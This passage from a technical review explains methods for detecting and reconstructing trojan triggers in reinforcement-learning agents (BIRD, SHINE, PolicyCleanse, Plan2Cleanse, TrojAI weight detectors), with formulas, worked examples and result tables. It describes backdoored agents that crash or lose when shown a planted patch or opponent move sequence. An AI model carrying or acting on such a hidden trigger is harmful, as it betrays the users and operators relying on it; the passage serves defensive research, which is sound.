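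BIRD does not always recover the attacker's exact patch either, but a rough copy is enough to detect the trojan if it makes the agent fail. Chen and colleagues report that BIRD's triggers are closer to the originals than those of Neural Cleanse and Pixel. They also found that the real and restored triggers strongly activated many of the same neurons, which later helps with repair.

### Working backwards from failures

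BIRD needs an environment that the attacker can't reach, which Yuan and colleagues argue is often unrealistic. For example, the buyer of a driving policy would usually have to get a simulator of real roads and traffic from a specialist supplier, and the attacker could be a customer of the same supplier. SHINE therefore uses recordings from the operating environment, where the trigger may appear at any time. The defender knows how each episode ended but not which steps contain the trigger.

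SHINE first uses an existing explanation method, EDGE, to look for the steps that best account for failure. EDGE fits a model that predicts the result of a recorded episode from its observations and actions. One recurrent network, a type of network with memory, summarises the episode up to each step, and another network summarises the episode as a whole. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar outputs, then turns the summaries into one number f_t per step. Finally, the model weights these numbers and adds them up:

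$$\hat y = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

ŷ predicts the return in games with a score, while in games that end in a win or a loss, EDGE converts the weighted numbers into a probability of each result. The weights w_t differ from episode to episode because the trigger can appear at a different time in each. SHINE treats the steps with the largest weights in failed episodes as the most likely to contain the trigger.

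A step can predict failure without causing it, though. In Breakout, the frame where the ball slips past the paddle strongly predicts a lost life, but a trigger could have caused the miss 20 steps earlier. Guo and Huang adapted SHINE as a baseline for telling triggered steps from normal ones and measured AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84. SHINE therefore picks out triggered steps much better than chance, but its selection probably includes some normal ones.

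SHINE next looks for what the selected steps have in common. It learns a mask m with a 1 for each part of the observation to keep and a 0 for each part to blank out. The aim is to blank out as much as possible while the policy still chooses the recorded action:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\, \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s \odot m)\big] - \lambda R(\theta), \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_j)$$

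The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, θ_j is the probability of keeping feature j, and R penalises masks that keep too much.

Suppose the selected steps include four Breakout frames with the patch in the corner. The ball is in a different place in each, and the agent moves left every time. If a mask keeps only the nine pixels of the patch, the agent still moves left in all four. In normal play the agent would need to see the ball and the paddle, so a single mask that preserved its actions in all four frames would have to keep far more of the screen. STRIP also relies on the trigger determining the output regardless of the rest of the input, but SHINE uses this property to recover the patch itself.

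A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so Yuan and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation:

$$m_j \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j} + \log\frac{u_j}{1-u_j}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, u_j is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. If θ_j is 0.9, then m_j exceeds one half in 90% of draws. At a low temperature, m_j is nearly always close to 0 or 1. SHINE can then improve all the θ values at once with gradients from the policy network, without running any games during this stage.

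For a patch, the restored trigger is the average value of the kept pixels over the selected steps. A final filter discards any trigger that covers too much of the observation. Yuan and colleagues give 5% as an example limit, which is about 350 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame.

When an opponent's actions are the trigger, SHINE selects a continuous stretch of steps from each episode. In the MuJoCo games, fixed entries of the observation describe the opponent's body, so the mask can select those entries. SHINE then averages the stretches step by step across episodes and uses the resulting sequence as the trigger actions. Because the attacker has already performed the trigger, SHINE doesn't have to construct a sequence of moves from scratch, as a search in a clean environment would.

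### How faithful SHINE's triggers are

Yuan and colleagues knew the real triggers, so they could measure how closely the restored ones matched. Their fidelity score is an F1 score for overlap, which combines precision (the share of the restored trigger that belongs to the real one) and recall (the share of the real trigger that SHINE recovered). A restored patch with all nine correct pixels and one extra would score 0.947.

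| Patch attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | STRIP | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.268 | 0.936 | 0.853 | 0.998 |
| Breakout | 0.296 | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.997 |
| Space Invaders | 0.217 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.998 |
| StarCraft teams | 0.045 | 0.896 | 0.811 | 0.936 |

The Atari attacks in the table are targeted. In the two-player games, where the other methods don't apply, SHINE scored 0.930 in You Shall Not Pass, 0.973 in humanoid sumo and 0.981 in the four-legged race. Yuan and colleagues also tested Pong triggers shaped like squares, crosses and equal signs, in sizes from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6. The lowest score was 0.959, for the largest square.

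A high fidelity score doesn't guarantee a useful trigger. FeatureRE scored 0.962 in Breakout, but an agent retrained on its trigger scored 15.4 in the operating environment, no better than the undefended agent's 16.4. SHINE scored 0.959 for the largest square in Pong, and retraining on its trigger raised the agent's score from −0.08 to 0.71. Although the games differ, the contrast is too large to dismiss. The fidelity score may not reflect errors that strongly affect the agent, such as a few wrong pixels.

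The step selection was essential. When Yuan and colleagues skipped it and fitted the mask to all recorded states, fidelity dropped and the retrained Pong agent scored 0.109 in the operating environment instead of 0.728. Its score in clean play was also lower, at −0.023 instead of 0.734. This fits the reasoning behind the mask, since states from ordinary play have no patch that explains the agent's action.

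SHINE needs few failed episodes. With 100 failed and 900 successful episodes of Pong, its fidelity was 0.998, and with 20 failed and 180 successful ones it was still 0.978. Losing twenty games of Pong is harmless, but twenty crashes of a delivery robot could do real damage. Yuan and colleagues call SHINE a "postmortem" defence and accept that the first attack can be harmful in critical applications.

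Yuan and colleagues also made the trigger appear very often in their Pong tests of SHINE. Even at the lowest rate, each step had a 10% chance of containing it. The probability that a 200-step episode contains no trigger is 0.9^200, less than one in a billion, so practically every recorded game contained the trigger many times, whether the agent won or lost. A real attacker might show the trigger only once, and most failures in the defender's recordings would then have ordinary causes. Yuan and colleagues argue that the mask penalty would still lead SHINE to the real trigger, but their tests don't show whether it would, because almost none of the recorded failures were trigger-free.

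SHINE's single mask also assumes that a patch stays in one place. Yuan and colleagues tried a moving patch in Pong but, like Chen and colleagues, couldn't get the attack to work properly. The attack cut the average score by 30.3% in the targeted version and 1.2% in the untargeted one. For moving patches, they propose fitting a separate mask to each selected state and looking for a pattern that recurs in different places.

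Yu and colleagues did get a moving trigger to work, the patch that appears in the four corners of the screen in a fixed order. BIRD recovered 74% of the performance lost to this attack, compared with 88% for ordinary attacks. SHINE recovered 88%, compared with slightly over 100% for ordinary attacks. These rates reflect both reconstruction and retraining, but Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer trigger identification. Both methods still recovered most of the lost performance, perhaps because a patch in a single corner already has some effect on the trained network.

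### Which method can a defender use?

| | BIRD | SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | clean | may contain the trigger |
| Recordings of triggered failures | not needed | needed, but without labels |
| Supplied value function | needed | not needed for a single agent |
| Access to the policy network | needed for repair | needed |
| Verdict on the policy | yes | no |
| When usable | before deployment | after failures have occurred |

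Of the two methods, only BIRD works for a defender who has just received a policy and has a clean simulator. If the supplier withholds the value function or replaces it with a clean one, BIRD's search loses its main source of information. SHINE doesn't need the value function in single-agent games, where the policy network and the recordings are enough, but it uses the agents' Q functions when it explains cooperative teams.

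SHINE is the natural choice for a deployed agent that keeps failing for no obvious reason, but it can't confirm that a trojan is the cause, because it produces a candidate trigger for clean agents too. Yuan and colleagues therefore retrain every agent without first deciding which ones are trojaned, and they report that this did little harm to clean agents. A buyer deciding whether to reject a supplier still needs to know whether the agent is trojaned, and could check by adding SHINE's restored trigger to every observation and measuring the return, as BIRD does. That check needs episodes in which the trigger would otherwise be absent, or at least rare.

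BIRD is also faster than SHINE. In single-agent games, Yu and colleagues timed trigger reconstruction at 12 minutes for BIRD and 4.8 hours for SHINE. Part of the gap comes from the number of episodes they ran first, which was 1,000 for BIRD and 10,000 for SHINE. Yuan and colleagues' own average for SHINE was longer, at 12 hours on one graphics processor. That is tolerable for investigating an attack afterward, but slow for screening many downloaded policies.

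SHINE's results may be hard to reproduce. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) used SHINE's official code for Atari games and exchanged several emails with its first author, but couldn't reach the published performance. In tests by Yu and colleagues, however, agents repaired with SHINE regained all or nearly all of their performance in Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. Yu and colleagues also write that SHINE struggles with the sequential triggers of two-player games, though their repaired agents won 47.2% of triggered matches in You Shall Not Pass, against 48.4% without the trigger. SHINE can evidently work outside the group that built it, but a defender who runs the public code may not reach the fidelity scores above.

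## How can a trojan be found when an opponent's behaviour sets it off?

When the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's movements, a defender with a simulator can play the opponent and try movements until the suspect policy collapses. PolicyCleanse automates this by training a neural network to play the opponent, and Plan2Cleanse does so by planning the opponent's moves with a search tree. Both need a simulator and the suspect policy's rewards, but their searches don't use the policy's weights or value function.

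### Training an opponent against the suspect

Guo and colleagues freeze the suspect policy, so that it plays but no longer learns, and train a second network as its opponent. Each training game has two phases. In the first, the opponent acts for N steps, and its reward at each step is the suspect's reward with the sign reversed. In the second, the opponent stands still for M = 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards, again with the sign reversed:

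$$R_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M-1} r_t$$

Here r_t is the suspect's reward at step t. If R_sum reaches a threshold T, the opponent gets a large bonus at step N, and otherwise it gets a large penalty. Guo, Li and Liu (2022), in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, set these at 1,000 and −1,000 points. Writing B for the bonus or penalty, the opponent learns to maximise

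$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N B$$

N is 40 for the four-legged bodies, which the papers call ants, and 10 for humanoids.

The wait solves part of the credit-assignment problem. If the opponent kept moving until the suspect fell, its later moves would get more credit than the ones that caused the fall. Because it stands still instead, there are no later moves to credit, and the fall counts as a reward at step N. At γ = 0.995, the first of ten moves gets 95% of that reward and the last gets 99.5%, so the wait doesn't show which of the ten mattered. If the trigger is an opponent standing still, the wait itself should activate the trojan without any training.

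For humanoids, the test of success is simply whether the suspect falls. Ants rarely fall, so Guo and colleagues use the outlier rule from Neural Cleanse with an anomaly index of 4 instead of 2. Chen and colleagues, the Plan2Cleanse team and not the one behind BIRD, write the same rule as

$$T = \text{median}(R_{\text{ref}}) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(R_{\text{ref}})$$

R_ref is a set of reference values for how badly the suspect agent does when nothing has activated a trojan. Chen and colleagues collect these values from 500 random action sequences. If the median is 100 and the MAD is 20, the threshold T is about 219. If the values followed a normal distribution, a harmless sequence would exceed T about once in 32,000 tries, though game returns can have longer tails.

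Guo and colleagues distorted the attacker's trigger by increasing amounts, running 1,000 trials in each game, to check that almost-correct moves also do damage. The damage shrank gradually as the distortion grew, so the opponent can improve its moves bit by bit.

Whether the trojan can be activated also depends on the bodies' starting positions, which are set by a random seed. In the earlier version, the trojan could be activated with only about 70% of seeds. PolicyCleanse therefore trains a separate opponent for each of many seeds and flags the suspect agent if any opponent finds a trigger.

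### How often PolicyCleanse finds a trigger

Guo and colleagues tested the method in four games: one with ants (Run to Goal) and three with humanoids (Run to Goal, You Shall Not Pass and sumo). Each game had 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents, and each trojaned agent had its own random trigger. Besides the usual BackdooRL trojans, which make an agent fail quickly when triggered, they also tested weaker variants that make it stand still or act randomly.

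After 2,000 training iterations, PolicyCleanse had found a trigger on at least 11.6% of starts for ants and at least 36.6% for humanoids. It found none for clean agents. Guo and colleagues therefore claim that a defender who combines many starts can reach 100% accuracy within 2,500 iterations. They also report that three starts are enough to catch every trojan.

The last claim doesn't fit the lowest shares. If each start succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent starts succeeds is

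$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each start has probability p of finding the trojan, three starts would catch 31% of trojans at p = 0.116 and 75% at p = 0.366. Differences between agents can't explain the gap, because they would make three starts catch fewer trojans than the formula 1 − (1 − p)³ predicts. When some trojans are easier to find than others, extra starts mostly find the easy ones again.

The two results probably describe different agents. Guo and colleagues write that the weaker variants are harder to detect because they cause fewer failures, at most 39.4% for ants. The earlier version covered only the fast-failing trojans and gave a minimum share of 46.7%, with medians above 60%. It already included the three-start test, and a single start detected about 80% of trojans in three of the four games. At 80% each, three starts would detect 99.2%, which would look like 100% on a graph.

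That explanation is incomplete, because even a share of 46.7% gives only 85% after three starts. Longer training may account for the rest. When Chen and colleagues ran PolicyCleanse on the humanoid race, it succeeded on 60.9% of starts within 1,000 episodes, and they attribute the original paper's 80% to training for 3,000 episodes. It is unclear how long Guo and colleagues trained for the three-start test, so part of the discrepancy remains unexplained.

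A defender who doesn't know which kind of trojan to expect should plan for the low detection rate of 11.6% per start, which means 38 starts for a 99% chance of detection. More starts also make it more likely that a clean agent will be wrongly flagged. If one start in a hundred raised a false alarm, 38 starts would flag 32% of clean agents. It is therefore as important that the method found no triggers in clean agents as that it succeeded on trojaned ones.

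Detection also depends on the length of the wait and the length of the attacker's trigger. In a humanoid test with 60 starts per agent, accuracy rose with longer waits and peaked at 50 steps. A shorter wait misses agents that have begun to fail but haven't yet fallen. PolicyCleanse also found a trigger on more starts as the attacker's trigger lengthened from 10 to 50 steps. In BackdooRL, shorter triggers do less harm, so the method is weakest against the less effective attacks.

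Guo and colleagues chose N partly by looking at a separate set of trojaned agents. A real defender has no such set and might choose a less suitable value. However, N doesn't need to match the trigger's length. The default trigger lasts 25 steps, but ten moves were enough to activate the humanoid trojans.

A full run of 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one Nvidia 2080 Ti, an older graphics card. According to the paper's appendix, the first trigger usually appeared within 1,000 iterations, or about two and a half hours.

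### Searching a tree of moves

PolicyCleanse has to train a new network for every start. In Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues replace this network with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the current state of the game, and each branch is a move by the opponent, with a value that estimates how much harm the suspect will suffer after that move. Plan2Cleanse also uses the triggers it finds to protect an agent during play.

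In one example, the opponent has a single joint, which it can set anywhere from −1 to 1. The search has tried two first moves. Setting the joint to −0.5 has a value of 1, and setting it to 0.6 has a value of 4. One round of the search has four steps.

1. **Selection.** The search follows the more promising branch, 0.6, and arrives at the state after that move.
2. **Expansion.** It has tried nothing from this state yet, so it draws a random second move, say −0.2. The simulator advances one step, and the suspect loses 1 point.
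3. **Rollout.** The simulator plays on to a fixed depth, with the suspect following its own policy. The suspect falls and loses another 10 points.
4. **Backup.** With γ = 0.9, the second move gets a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The first move cost the suspect nothing by itself, so its new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This replaces the old value of 4.

If the suspect had stayed upright and lost nothing in the rollout, the second move would have had a value of 1 and the first move a new estimate of 0.9. The search would have kept the old value of 4, because it only replaces a value with a higher one.

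Averaging the results of each branch, as many versions of tree search do, would work badly here because triggers are rare. A branch that leads to a 10-point fall in the suspect's score once in 100 tries averages a fall of 0.1, less than a branch that lowers the score by half a point every time. Keeping the maximum preserves the one success, but it also preserves falls that happened by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore replay each candidate sequence and accept it only if it reliably makes the suspect fail.

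A joint that can take any value has infinitely many settings, so the search also needs a rule for choosing new ones. Plan2Cleanse assigns every possible setting to the nearest one it has already tried, which divides the range into regions called Voronoi cells. In the example, the boundary lies halfway between −0.5 and 0.6, at 0.05, and everything above it belongs to 0.6. When the search next adds a first move, it draws from the whole range with probability ω, and otherwise from the cell with the highest value. If it draws 0.8, the upper cell splits at 0.7. Cells therefore become smaller in promising regions, while occasional draws from the whole range can still find promising settings elsewhere. With a humanoid, the same rule applies to 17 joint controls at once.

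### Plan2Cleanse against PolicyCleanse

Chen and colleagues compared both methods with random moves in the two Run to Goal games and a simulated mobile network. In the network, the suspect policy assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power, and one malicious phone acts as the opponent by reporting a particular sequence of signal measurements. The three kinds of network trojan reacted to their triggers almost always, sometimes or rarely. Each environment had ten trojaned policies. The table gives the share of 500 starts on which each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes.

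| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trojan reacts almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trojan reacts sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trojan reacts rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse performs about as well as Plan2Cleanse only when the trojan reacts almost every time. With a less reliable trojan, the same move sometimes earns the bonus and sometimes the penalty, so the network PolicyCleanse trains probably learns slowly. Plan2Cleanse keeps its best result however many other attempts fail. It still found nothing on about a quarter of starts with the least responsive trojans, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no search of this kind is guaranteed to find a rare trigger.

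In the ant experiments, the opponent trained by PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves within 1,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues suggest that ants have a limited range of movement, so random moves often hit a trigger by accident. The comparison gave both approaches the same number of episodes, but it comes from the developers of the competing method, and PolicyCleanse might have done better with more training.

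Chen and colleagues also report that Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulator steps per trigger against humanoids, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For ants, the figures were 384 and 1,296. These averages seem unlikely to measure the steps needed to find a first trigger. The humanoid search looks ten steps ahead, so 46 steps amount to fewer than five complete sequences. That is too few for the search tree to guide the choice of moves, and random moves found a trigger on only 3% of starts in up to 1,000 episodes. The averages make more sense if they count every trigger found, because once a search has found one working sequence, similar ones often work too. The success rates in the table are more reliable evidence that Plan2Cleanse has an advantage.

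Plan2Cleanse worked well even with poor reward signals. When Chen and colleagues replaced the usual rewards with a single +1 or −1 at the end of the game, it still found triggers on nearly all of 30 starts. Random noise in the rewards also made little difference.

The same team adapted the search to patch triggers, with less convincing results. For each frame of an Atari game, the method paints over one of 49 squares at a time and checks whether the agent changes its action. A frame counts only if exactly one square changes the action, and the square identified in the most frames is the suspected location. The method needs frames that contain the trigger, so it can't be used in a clean environment. For a square patch, 14 of the 15 frames that counted identified the right location. For a clean agent shown the same kind of frames, 9 of the 18 that counted identified the same square. These are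 1.4% and 0.9% of all 1,000 frames, which leaves little room for a threshold between trojaned and clean agents.

### A trojan or an ordinary weakness?

Both methods search for any behaviour that makes the suspect agent fail, but clean agents can have such weaknesses too. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with normally trained agents in MuJoCo games, including You Shall Not Pass and humanoid sumo. They froze an agent and trained an opponent against it with a reward for winning, which is nearly the same method as PolicyCleanse. In You Shall Not Pass, the trained opponent stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up but fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner lost control even though it could easily have passed.

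To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the same adversary, but blinding made it worse against a normal opponent, which beat it 78% of the time. The adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw, as a trigger does.

The harmful poses came from optimising the opponent against the particular agent it faced, over 20 million steps of play. Opponents that merely behaved strangely, by moving randomly or lying limp, won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout.

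As with other blind spots, only the attacker's intent separates a trojan from an ordinary weakness in principle, so a defender has to rely on indirect signs. The most useful sign is how the search performs on clean agents. Guo and colleagues found no triggers in their 50 clean agents per game, and Chen and colleagues found none in clean models either, including during 100,000 episodes with noisy rewards. A trojan therefore seems much easier to find than an ordinary weakness.

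The searches are also much shorter than the one that produced the adversarial policies. Chen and colleagues treat a PolicyCleanse iteration as one episode. If that is right, a full run against a humanoid takes about 150,000 steps, less than 1% of what Gleave and colleagues used. The opponent in PolicyCleanse also acts for only ten steps, while an adversarial policy can act throughout the game. These limits probably keep false alarms down. A longer search might catch trojans that respond rarely, but it would also come closer to finding the weaknesses that clean agents are known to have, so the absence of false alarms is evidence only for searches with limits like those tested.

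The choice of clean agents also matters. In the earlier version of PolicyCleanse, all the trojaned agents were recurrent networks trained by imitation, while the clean agents in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass had no memory and had learned through ordinary competitive training. An agent trained by imitation might be more fragile than the one it imitates, even without a trojan. Recurrent agents trained to imitate only normal play would be a better control, because any triggers found in them would have to be ordinary weaknesses.

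In their appendix, Guo and colleagues address the objection by citing the result for clean agents and by pointing out that most restored triggers lie close to the attacker's trigger and far from normal play on a two-dimensional map of the actions. Distance from normal play proves little, because a humanoid lying contorted on the ground would also be far from it. Closeness to the attacker's trigger is better evidence, but only a researcher who planted the trojan can measure it.

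Chen and colleagues put numbers on that closeness. They compared sequences of ten actions by Euclidean distance, which is zero for identical sequences.

| Average distance between | Ants | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| attacker's trigger and restored triggers | 1.88 | 2.51 |
| attacker's trigger and normal play | 2.38 | 3.70 |
| restored triggers and normal play | 2.54 | 4.37 |

The restored triggers are closer to the attacker's trigger than normal play is, especially for humanoids, but they are still far from copies. The comparison also leaves out other kinds of sequences, such as random ones. If those were just as close to the attacker's trigger, the distances would show only that the search had moved away from normal play.

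During the waiting period, a defender could also check whether the agent recovers once the opponent's pose is out of sight. A triggered BackdooRL agent remembers the trigger and keeps failing after it ends, whereas an agent confused by a strange pose should recover. Having the opponent stand still may not be enough for this test, because a motionless pose can also make an agent fail. In humanoid sumo, one of Gleave and colleagues' adversaries knelt in the middle of the ring, and its victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The defender could instead hide the opponent's position during the wait, as Gleave and colleagues did for whole games, which would remove the pose from view without erasing the agent's memory of the trigger. An agent that still collapsed would be a much stronger suspect, provided that clean agents can cope without seeing the opponent's position.

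The distinction between a trojan and an ordinary weakness may hardly matter when deciding whether to deploy an agent, since one that an opponent can defeat with ten odd movements is unsafe whoever is to blame. It matters more when accusing the supplier or judging what a repair has achieved. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against its adversary, the victim learned to resist that adversary, but a new round of training produced another that could beat it. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that victims retrained against stronger adversaries also resisted attacks from other algorithms. PolicyCleanse likewise retrains the suspect agent on the triggers it finds. If some of those triggers are ordinary weaknesses, the agent may become more robust while its trojan remains.

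## Can a trojan be detected without finding its trigger?

The searches described so far end with a pattern or a sequence of moves that makes the suspect agent fail. A defender who has a large collection of agents, and knows which are trojaned, can instead train a detector to tell trojaned agents from clean ones by their weights or by their responses to ordinary observations. The detector then estimates the probability that a new agent is trojaned, without searching for a trigger.

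Most of the evidence on this approach comes from TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators trained 19,264 networks for the tests, about half of them trojaned. Only 1,912 are agents. The rest classify images, find objects in them, process text or detect malware.

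### How a TrojAI round works

Each round covers one task and has three sets of models. The training set is public and labeled to show which models are trojaned. The test and holdout sets stay on NIST's servers. Teams submit their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST runs them on the test models with no network connection. For each model, the detector must return the probability that the model is trojaned.

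Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could in principle tune a detector to the hidden test set by trial and error. NIST can check for this with the holdout set, because a detector tuned this way should do worse on models outside the test set.

The original score was cross-entropy. If y_i is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and p_i is the detector's answer, then over N models

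$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Lower cross-entropy is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the labels are. The evaluators considered a round beaten once a detector's cross-entropy fell below a set value. A target of half of 0.693 would be 0.3465, which a detector could reach by giving the right answer a probability of 0.707 every time.

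The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 for an answer of 0.9 and 4.6 for an answer of 0.99, while an answer of 1 makes the whole score infinite. Teams soon began keeping their answers away from 0 and 1, and they spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities that were already on the correct side of 0.5. The programme eventually made AUROC its main score instead.

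AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the outputs. If a detector outputs 0.6 for every clean model and 0.8 for every trojaned one, its AUROC is a perfect 1. But its cross-entropy is 0.57, and a user who flagged everything above 0.5 would reject all the clean models. Both scores are therefore worth checking.

### The four rounds on agents

| Round | Task | Trigger | Behaviour when triggered | Training / test / holdout |
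|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld, July 2023 | cross a line of lava by its one safe square | all numbers in the observation change | enters the lava | 238 / 238 / 238 |
| Randomised Lavaworld, August 2023 | find a way past scattered lava | five lava squares form a cross | enters the cross | 222 / 296 / 296 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | choose the object seen at the start | a pattern of wall colours | chooses the other object | 48 / 48 / 48 |
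| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | drive to a target, avoid an obstacle | bystanders flank or follow the agent | drives at the obstacle | 80 / 80 / 80 |

The first three rounds use MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In Lavaworld, the agent sees the 7 × 7 squares in front of it, each described by three whole numbers. The agent earns between 0.1 and 1 point for reaching the goal, and more for a faster route. The trigger replaces each number o in the observation with ao + b, where the attacker chose a and b in advance. When the trigger is present during training, the agent earns points for entering lava instead. This trigger covers the whole observation, so BIRD's bias toward small patches would make it harder to find.

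Randomised Lavaworld has an in-distribution trigger much like the crossed rivers of lava described earlier. Once the agent has seen the cross, the reward stays altered until the end of the episode, and only the five squares of the cross give a reward. A simple fully connected network is enough for either lava task, but the networks in the second round were much bigger. Their files average about 69 megabytes per agent, compared with 0.3 in the first round.

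In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with an object, walks down a corridor, and has to turn left or right towards a matching object. It can't see the first object when it makes the choice, so it needs a network with memory, such as a recurrent one. A trojaned agent also has to remember the wall colours, because the trigger disappears from view before the choice.

Safety Gymnasium is the closest of the four to a physical robot. A wheeled agent senses its surroundings with a simulated lidar and sets the speed of each wheel, so its actions are continuous. Other objects normally wander at random, but when they flank or follow the agent, it attacks the obstacle. This is an opponent-action trigger, except that the moving objects are bystanders rather than opponents.

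Reese and colleagues tabulate results for weight analysis and trigger reconstruction in the two lava rounds but not in the two later rounds, so the comparison below omits the two triggers that depend on memory or movement. A high score in Colorful Memory would also be less certain because the test set is small. If it contains 24 trojaned and 24 clean agents, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05.

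### Summarising the weights

Training a trojan into a network changes its weights, and a detector can look for traces of that change without running the agent. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), one of the competing teams, computed summary statistics for each layer, including the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and asymmetry of the weights and the largest singular values of the weight matrix. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions, so an unusually strong response to one pattern might show up as one unusually large value. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learned from the labelled models which combinations of statistics go with a trojan.

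ICSI's detector had an AUROC of 0.99 in Lavaworld and 0.95 in Randomised Lavaworld, with cross-entropies of 0.09 and 0.23. It took 616 seconds for all the Lavaworld agents, or about 2.6 seconds each, while PolicyCleanse needs hours for one agent. The detector also needs no simulator.

Another advantage of summary statistics is that they don't depend on the order of the neurons. Consider a tiny network with one input x and two hidden neurons. The first multiplies x by 2 and the second by 5, and the output is 3 times the first minus the second. For positive x, the result is 6x − 5x = x. If the two neurons swap places, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights changes from (2, 5, 3, −1) to (5, 2, −1, 3). Two networks trained from different random starts may likewise do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so comparing them weight by weight can be meaningless.

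SRI International, another team, built the insensitivity to order into the detector itself. The reasoning starts with a function f of three numbers. Up to second order, its Taylor series has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the numbers themselves and nine for their products. If reordering the numbers must never change the result, all three first-order coefficients have to be equal, and the nine second-order ones can take only two different values, one for squares and one for products of different numbers. That leaves four free coefficients:

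$$f = k_0 + k_1 S + k_2 S^2 + k_3 Q$$

Here S is the sum of the numbers and Q is the sum of their squares. With 100 numbers, an unrestricted function would have 10,101 coefficients, but this one still has four. A detector with fewer coefficients needs fewer labelled models to learn from. SRI extended the idea to whole weight matrices, where the rows and columns can both change order, and stacked several such layers into a deep network.

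SRI used a simpler version of the detector on agents. It took a histogram of each layer's weights and another of its eigenvalues, and its learned part ignored the order of the layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 and a cross-entropy of 0.20 in Lavaworld. SRI tested the version that learns from raw weights only on small networks that detect malware in PDF files, where it scored 0.80 and histograms scored 0.67. That version often needed too much memory for larger networks. The Lavaworld result is good evidence for histograms, but it doesn't show that a detector can learn useful features from an agent's raw weights.

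### A linear detector, worked by hand

The simplest TrojAI detector treats each weight as a separate measurement and fits a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability. A network has far more weights than a round has training models, so the detector first picks the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

Suppose every agent has only two weights, and the defender has four labelled agents.

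| Training agent | First weight | Second weight | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| clean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| trojaned | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| trojaned | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

There are four ways to pair a trojaned agent with a clean one. The trojaned agent has the larger first weight in three of the pairs, so that weight alone has an AUROC of 0.75. The second weight is larger in all four and has an AUROC of 1. The detector keeps the second weight, w₂, and fits a curve such as

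$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10\,w_2 - 7)}}$$

which gives the answers in the last column. A new agent with a second weight of 0.8 gets a probability of 0.73. In a real network, some weights will separate a few hundred training agents by luck, so what counts is the score on agents the detector has not seen.

The basic version of the linear detector had an AUROC of 1.00 in Lavaworld and 0.89 in Randomised Lavaworld. Its cross-entropy in the second round was 0.69, no better than always predicting 0.5. It evidently ranked the agents quite well but gave some of them badly wrong probabilities. None of the seven versions that Reese and colleagues list had a cross-entropy below 0.65 in that round.

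Some of those versions sort the weights in each block by size, which removes the effect of neuron order. Sorting helped a lot with image classifiers trained from separate random starts, raising the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one type that reads handwritten digits. But it also discards information about which weights are connected. In the tiny network above, sorting the two layers gives (2, 5) and (−1, 3). A network in which the neuron with input weight 5 had output weight 3 would give the same lists, even though it computes 13x instead of x. Sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of image classifiers fine-tuned from public models, whose neurons were already in matching order.

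Sorting the weights made almost no difference for agents. This is odd if the agents started from different random weights, because unsorted weights should then be hard to compare. The agents may have started from the same weights, or the detector may have relied on weights whose position has a fixed meaning, such as the bias for moving forward, which is in the same position in every agent.

### How far the weight results extend beyond agents

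Both kinds of weight detector were also tested in other rounds. The next table gives their AUROCs. The linear detector's scores are for its basic version. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no score for that detector.

| Round | Kind of model | Weight statistics | Linear detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | object detector | – | 0.96 |
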